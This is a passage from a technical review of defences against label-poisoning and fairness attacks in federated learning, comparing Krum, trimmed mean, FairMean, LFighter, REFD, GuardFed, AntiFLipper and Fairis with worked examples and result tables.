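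On the census and Reddit tasks, Krum and the trimmed mean stopped the attack almost completely. On CIFAR-10 they largely prevented the unfairness, but accuracy still fell by about 28 points. The gap grew by only 6 points, so most of that loss must have been spread over all ten classes. Judged by the gap alone, the defences would seem to have succeeded, even though the model misclassified more than a third of the images.

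Rance and Svoboda don't explain the lost accuracy. The loss is puzzling because their plot of Krum's client rankings on this task shows the attacker consistently last. If the server had excluded the attacker in every round, the attack should have done no harm. The plot and the accuracy figures may come from different runs.

Weak differential privacy gave no protection on CIFAR-10 in any setting tested. Its small figure on the census task is misleading because the baseline is a model that the defence had already made unfair. With no attacker, weak differential privacy widened the census gap by 51.72 points, almost as much as the attack did without a defence, while the trimmed mean widened it by 1.95 points and Krum by 0.53.

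### Why a filter can mistake rare data for an attack

Rance and Svoboda illustrate the cost of filtering with six honest clients that train a model of the logical function OR. Its output is 1 if at least one of two input digits is 1. Half of each client's examples are 00. The other half are 10 for five of the clients (group A) and 01 for the sixth (group B), so only one client holds 01. (The paper's text describes inputs that would all have the output 1, which would leave nothing to learn. The inputs given here fit the shares and accuracies it reports.)

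| Rule | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Krum | 92% | 100% | 50% |

Group A's examples fit a model that copies the first digit, and group B's fit one that copies the second. Both filters rejected the sixth client's update as malicious, so the model never learned that 01 gives 1. That input makes up a twelfth of all the data, so overall accuracy stayed at 92 percent while the sixth client's accuracy fell to 50 percent. Giving unusual clients more weight after filtering would not help, because the filter has already removed the sixth client's update.

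Suppose that, in the same example, the correct answer were instead the first digit. Group A's examples would all still be correct, but the sixth client's label for 01 would be false, and that client would be poisoning the model. All six clients would send exactly the same updates as before. A filter that uses only the updates must make the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Rance and Svoboda conclude that no unsupervised filter, meaning one without labelled data or other outside information, can accept every honest client and reject every attack.

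This holds however sophisticated the filter is, but it doesn't show how often honest and malicious updates look alike in practice. Rance and Svoboda offer some evidence that the two do look alike. In their two-dimensional plot of models of handwritten digits, the models from clients that held only 0s and 1s lay close to those from clients carrying out a backdoor attack, though they acknowledge that such a plot exaggerates the similarity. On CIFAR-10, Krum consistently ranked some honest clients below others even though the data were randomly divided. But the census results show that filtering can do very little harm. A single correctly labelled 01 would be enough to tell the two OR cases apart, and several of the defences below depend on such outside information.

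### When plain averaging does better

A client that only relabels its data is easier to contain than one that tampers with its update. Each example changes the scores by the predicted probabilities minus the label, and that vector's length is at most √2 whatever the label is. Rance and Svoboda's attacker, by contrast, can send arbitrarily extreme parameters.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that this difference can reverse the usual advice. They prove that if clients poison only their labels and the data are sufficiently uneven, plain averaging is order-optimal, meaning that no other rule can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. In their experiments, robust rules didn't always do better than averaging.

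Robust rules such as the median and trimmed mean can discard the only update from a client that has seen a class and keep updates from clients that haven't. In the earlier case, ten clients each hold a different class. The client with airplanes raises the constant for that class by 0.9 units and the other nine lower it by 0.1, so the average change is zero. The median is −0.1, and so is a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end. The same happens for every other class.

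In Jebreel and colleagues' experiments with one digit per client and no attacker, the coefficient of variation of recall for 7s was 0.27 with plain averaging and 2.50 with the median. Recall was therefore extremely unstable with the median.

Filtering works much better when data are spread evenly across clients. On evenly mixed digits, plain averaging got about half right under the paired attack in *AntiFLipper*, while multi-Krum reached 98.7 percent accuracy. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, plain averaging did slightly better than the two existing defences tested, but results varied so much between runs that we can conclude only that the defences had lost their advantage.

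The theorem also doesn't protect every class, because it concerns the model's overall error, and a rare class adds little to that. If dishonest clients hold most of the examples of a rare disease, a model trained with plain averaging will learn those clients' labels.

### Giving badly served clients more weight

Some aggregation rules are designed to make the model fairer by giving more weight to clients for which it works badly. One of them, q-FFL, multiplies each client's gradient by its loss raised to a power $q$. Such rules conflict with filters, which remove the unusual clients that the fairness rules give more weight. They also help attackers. Zheng and colleagues point out that a client with false labels also has a high loss, because the model's predictions don't match those labels, and that the server can't distinguish it from an honest client for which the model works badly.

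Their method, FairMean, keeps the extra weight but limits it. A client with loss $z$ multiplies its gradient by

$$a(z) = 1 + \kappa\,\frac{z}{z+\tau}$$

before sending it, and the server takes a plain average. The weight rises with the loss but never exceeds $1+\kappa$, and $\tau$ is the loss at which a client gets half of the possible increase. The table compares it with q-FFL for $q$, $\kappa$ and $\tau$ all equal to 1.

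| Client's loss | Weight, q-FFL | Weight, FairMean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.9 |

Under q-FFL, the client with the highest loss has 36 times the weight of the client with the lowest, compared with about 1.6 times under FairMean.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, without poisoning, the model that minimises FairMean's objective has losses at least as even across clients, by their measure, as the model that minimises the average loss. With poisoning, the error in each round's average gradient is at most

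$$\delta\,\bigl[(1+\kappa)A + 2\kappa G\bigr]$$

where $\delta$ is the fraction of poisoned clients, $A$ limits how far a poisoned gradient can be from the honest average, and $G$ limits the size of honest gradients. Setting $\kappa$ to zero gives plain averaging and the smallest bound, $\delta A$. Any priority for badly served clients therefore weakens the guarantee against poisoning, though only by a limited amount.

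The next table compares plain averaging with other rules under their paired attack on CIFAR-10. AdaFed, another fairness method, rescales the clients' gradients and then searches for a direction that improves the model for all clients.

| Rule | Average accuracy | Variance | Worst client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 71.54% | 40.85 | 54.57% |
| Plain averaging | 59.98% | 203.39 | 32.96% |
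| q-FFL | 62.66% | 131.22 | 38.42% |
| q-FFL with trimmed mean | 34.29% | 379.87 | 8.73% |
| AdaFed | 61.71% | 106.28 | 50.53% |
| FairMean | 61.37% | 99.34 | 50.97% |

Adding a trimmed mean to q-FFL was far worse than using no defence. It nearly tripled the variance and left one honest client with less than 9 percent accuracy. When the two clients used random false labels instead, the worst-off client's accuracy was 0.49 percent. Without an attack, trimming made no difference to q-FFL's results, probably because the researchers switched it off when there was nobody to exclude. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm trimming does when every client is honest.

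FairMean had the lowest variance and the best result for the worst-off client, but AdaFed came close on both. The 0.44-point difference for the worst-off client is too small to show which is better. FairMean clearly improves on plain averaging, though its variance is still more than twice that of the clean run.

FairMean also assumes that poisoned clients follow the rules except in their labels. Each client calculates and applies its own weight, so a client that tampers with its update can ignore the limit. FairMean offers no protection against Rance and Svoboda's attack.

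### Looking only at the affected classes

A filter can be more precise if it checks the part of the model that the attack changes most. False labels push the source and target scores in the opposite direction from true labels and barely change the scores for other classes. In a large network, comparing whole updates hides this difference.

Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a network of 11 million parameters twice from the same global model, first with the original labels and then with its cat examples relabelled as dogs. They then measured the angle between the two gradients.

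| Part of the gradient | Angle between honest and poisoned |
|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 69° |
| Output weights for cat and dog | 115° |
| Output weights for the other eight classes | 18° |

Krum would measure almost no difference between these two updates. Jebreel and colleagues' defence, which later papers call LFighter, uses only the output layer. It adds up the size of the clients' gradients for each class and takes the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target. It then divides the clients into two clusters by their gradients for those classes, multiplies each cluster's share of the clients by the typical widest angle within it, and excludes the cluster with the lower result. If 14 honest clients differ by 60 degrees and 6 attackers by 20, the results are 0.7 × 60 = 42 and 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the server excludes the attackers.

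This procedure always excludes one of the clusters, even when every client is honest. In runs without an attack, this did little harm to the class the attacks were meant to target. With evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data, that class's recall was as stable as under plain averaging. But a few honest clients with similar, unusual data could form a small, tight cluster, and the published results don't include separate figures for such clients.

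When each client holds only one class, the server uses a different procedure. It sorts the clients into however many clusters it finds and looks for two with the same dominant class, then treats the smaller one as relabelled data. It also excludes any client outside a cluster, so that a single attacker can't escape. But a cluster needs at least two members, so the only hospital that treats a rare disease would be excluded too. The experiments didn't test this case, because every digit had ten clients.

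### Counting predictions on reference data

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fabricated Flips*, proposed a defence called REFD that checks how each client's model behaves instead of comparing parameters. They designed it against attackers who have no data and train on synthetic images, some of which push the model towards one class. The server keeps a small labelled set with equal numbers of each class and runs every submitted model on it. It calculates a balance value $B$, which is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the number of predictions per class, and a confidence value $V$, which is the average of the highest predicted probabilities. When the two count equally, the score is

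$$D = \frac{2BV}{B+V}$$

The server discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring models. The following example uses 1,000 reference pictures in ten classes, with an assumed confidence of 0.8 throughout.

| Client's model | Standard deviation of counts | $B$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, all classes | 10 | 0.100 | 0.178 |
| Reads the source class as the target class | 45 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| Honest, predicts only the two classes it holds | 200 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
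| Predicts one class for everything | 300 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

REFD is well suited to detecting a model that predicts only one class. It can also detect ordinary label flipping, because the target class gets too many predictions. But an honest client whose model predicts only two classes after local training scores worse than the label flipper, so the server would discard the honest client first. Like any measure based on prediction counts, REFD's score also misses a swap between two classes.

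In Huang and colleagues' tests, a fifth of the clients were dishonest. On very uneven Fashion-MNIST data, REFD reached accuracies of more than 70 percent and close to 75 percent against the two versions of their attack, while Bulyan, which combines multi-Krum with a trimmed mean, reached about 40 percent. So REFD can work well overall on uneven data, even if it misjudges some honest clients. But the paper doesn't report recall for individual classes, and a rare class could have failed without much effect on overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues recommend combining REFD with other defences because it was weaker than existing ones against an attack that doesn't change balance or confidence very much.

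### Testing each update for fairness

A server with labelled data can also test directly how each update changes the accuracy gap. Rance and Svoboda tried rejecting clients whose models made the global model much less fair. On CIFAR-10, their attack then widened the gap by only 0.34 points, compared with about 6 under Krum and the trimmed mean.

They also constructed a case in which this test excludes an honest client. The function is now XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1. Five clients have equal numbers of 00, 10 and 11. The sixth has all four inputs, including 01, which makes up about 4 percent of the combined data. With plain averaging, the model learned the function perfectly. It never learned 01 when the fairness test was used, and the sixth client's accuracy was 75 percent.

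The likely reason is that a straight line can separate the correct answers for the first three inputs but not for all four. To learn the fourth, the model has to reorganise what it has already learned, and it may get worse before it improves. The test evaluates only the next global model, so it rejects the update that would eventually have made the model fairer. A server could give new clients several rounds before judging them, but dishonest clients would get those rounds too.

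GuardFed, proposed by Li and colleagues, combines a fairness test with a test of the update's direction. In their experiments, the server holds 1 percent of the original training data and generates synthetic records equal to another 4 percent. It trains a reference model on these records, weighted so that the sensitive trait and the label are statistically independent. Each client then gets a trust score

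$$\text{Trust} = \text{Dev} \cdot e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}}$$

Dev is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the reference update, with negative values set to zero. Fair is the equality-of-opportunity gap of the client's model, and $\tau$ sets how much the gap lowers the score. With a cosine of 0.8 and $\tau = 5$, a client with a gap of 0.05 scores 0.62 and one with a gap of 0.40 scores 0.11. The server averages the updates of all clients whose scores are above a threshold.

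In the test on uneven COMPAS data where clients swapped the sensitive trait, the gap was 0.409 under plain averaging, 0.139 under the median and 0.004 under GuardFed. Accuracy was close to 65 percent in each case. When some of the attackers swapped the trait and others tampered with their updates, the gap was 0.258 under the median and 0.055 under GuardFed.

The same experiments show that a defence against accuracy attacks can itself harm a group. On evenly divided Adult data with no attacker, the gap was 0.274 under FLTrust, which also compares updates with a reference model, and 0.018 under plain averaging. Accuracy differed by less than a point between the two.

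GuardFed's main weakness is that its fairness test relies on little real data. One percent of the standard Adult training set is about 326 records. High-earning women make up about 3.6 percent of the data, so a random sample of that size would contain around 12 of them. The synthetic records are modelled on the same few people and add no independent information about them. When Li and colleagues increased the server data set from 4 to 10 percent, the gap under the mixed attack on Adult fell from about 0.07 to 0.01. Giving fairness too much weight can also do harm, and at $\tau = 50$ the attacked model broke down completely.

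### Asking the clients

Servers without clean data can ask clients how well the global model works for them. The simplest version of this defence excludes clients that report low accuracy, so it would exclude the victims of a class-targeted attack. For example, if the shared model stops recognising melanoma, a cancer clinic that reports 42 percent accuracy would look like an attacker.

*AntiFLipper* avoids this by using how many examples each client has of each class. The server calculates the expected accuracy for a client's mix of classes and subtracts it from the accuracy the client reports. For the cancer clinic, both are 42 percent, so the difference is zero. A client with false labels usually reports a lower accuracy than expected, because the model's predictions often don't match those labels. *AntiFLipper* also compares the direction of each client's output-layer update with the median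 direction. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results when 8 of 20 clients are dishonest.

| Rule | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, moderately uneven | Attackers found, moderately uneven | Honest clients excluded, moderately uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.1% | 44.2% | – | – |
| Multi-Krum | 72.9% | 60.8% | 75% | 33% |
| LFighter | 73.2% | 59.0% | 46% | 8% |
| *AntiFLipper* | 73.3% | 72.0% | 100% | 0% |

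Multi-Krum, LFighter and *AntiFLipper* were about equally accurate on evenly distributed data. Moderately uneven data lowered the accuracy of multi-Krum and LFighter by more than 12 points but hardly affected *AntiFLipper*. On very uneven data with no attackers, a version that used the reported accuracies without the correction excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients, while the corrected version excluded none.

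Excluding a dishonest client also removes its correctly labelled data. When attackers relabelled only a quarter of their examples, plain averaging reached 73.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.1 percent for *AntiFLipper*. The drop in accuracy could be greater for a class that few other clients have examples of.

The method fails when data are very uneven and attackers report results for their original labels. Under these conditions, it found only 1 of 24 attackers over three runs and was about as accurate as plain averaging. The correction that protects honest clients with unusual data also protects attackers, because the attackers' own reports largely determine the expected recall for the classes they hold.

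*Fairis* (August 2026) relies on reports about groups instead of classes. Each client measures the equality-of-opportunity gap $F_k$ of its local model and sends it with the update. The server gives the client the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

where $\eta$ is slightly greater than 1. Suppose $\eta$ is 1.01 and three clients report gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22. Their weights are 9, 45 and 45 percent. With $\eta = 1.32$ the first client would get 18 percent, so a value closer to 1 penalises bias more.

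The paper proves three properties of this rule, and one of its authors checked the proofs by computer. A client's weight falls whenever its gap grows and the other gaps stay the same, every client keeps some weight, and a client with a gap above zero can't get the weight it would have if it were perfectly fair. These properties don't limit the damage from a client that can make its update as large as it likes, so the server also shortens any update longer than a limit $C$. Client $k$ can then move the global model by at most $\omega_k C$ per round.

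These guarantees concern influence, not the fairness of the finished model. In tests with three clients, one of them dishonest, the rule worked best on Taiwanese credit card data. There, an attack that lowered the accuracy of the dishonest client's own model by only about half a point left that client with a weight of 19.8 percent, compared with 33.3 percent under equal weighting. On Adult, the attacker got slightly more than an equal share in three of four tests, because the honest clients' models were already so biased that its own model looked fair by comparison. The "some weight" that a client keeps can also be very small. On German credit data, the strongest attack left the dishonest client with 0.5 percent. The rule would treat an honest client with an equally wide gap the same way.

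The defence depends on clients reporting their gaps truthfully. If the first client in the example falsely reported a gap of zero, its weight would rise from 9 to 39 percent, more than either honest client has. *Fairis* assumes that this doesn't happen and suggests cryptographic proofs that a client calculated its score correctly, but doesn't provide them.

Even truthful scores can be misleading. Suppose the global model finds every case of a disease at one hospital and none at another, perhaps because they use different scanners. The first hospital's cases are 99 men and 1 woman, and the second's are 1 man and 99 women. Each hospital truthfully reports a gap of zero between men and women, but over both hospitals the model detects 99 percent of cases in men and 1 percent in women. A client that trains its model to miss the disease in everybody also has a gap of zero, so it gets the largest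 weight. *Fairis* therefore does not defend against attacks that harm all groups equally within the targeted class.

### What the server has to know

The defences replace the missing information about clients' data in different ways.

| Defence | Clean labelled data | Individual updates | Known classes or groups | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, trimmed mean | no | yes | no | no |
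| LFighter | no | yes | no | no |
| REFD | yes | yes | classes | no |
| Fairness test of each update | yes | yes | classes or groups | no |
| GuardFed | yes | yes | groups | no |
| *AntiFLipper* | no | yes | classes | if data are very uneven |
| Fairis | no | yes, to limit their size | groups | yes |
| FairMean | no | no | no | clients must apply their own weights |

Clean data are the most useful addition, because they let the server decide cases that it can't decide from updates alone, as in the OR example. But they are hardest to get for the classes where they would help most. If only one hospital treats a disease, a clean test set would probably have to come from that hospital, which might be the attacker. Group tests also require the server to know in advance which groups to compare, so a model can pass a test for sex and still fail people of one ethnicity.

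Almost all of these defences require access to each client's update, which many federations deliberately prevent. Updates can reveal information about the data used to compute them, so some servers use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients want to send 3.0 and 2.0 and agree on 7.4, the server receives 10.4 and −5.4, which still add up to 5.0 but don't individually reveal either client's update.

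The server then can't compare, sort, cluster or test individual models. This rules out Krum, the trimmed mean, LFighter, REFD, GuardFed and Rance and Svoboda's fairness test in their ordinary form. *AntiFLipper* could still collect its counts as sums but would lose its check on the direction of updates, which catches many of the clients that falsify their reports. Fairis could tell clients what weights to apply, but the server couldn't shorten oversized updates, which Fairis relies on to limit an attacker's influence. FairMean still works because the server only needs the average, but the server can't check that clients apply the correct weights, as FairMean assumes.

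With secure aggregation, the server can still test the global model and go back to an earlier version if recall for a class collapses. If it knows who took part in each round, it can also look for clients that were present whenever recall fell. That search takes many rounds, and it fails when every client takes part every time, as is common in small federations of hospitals or companies.
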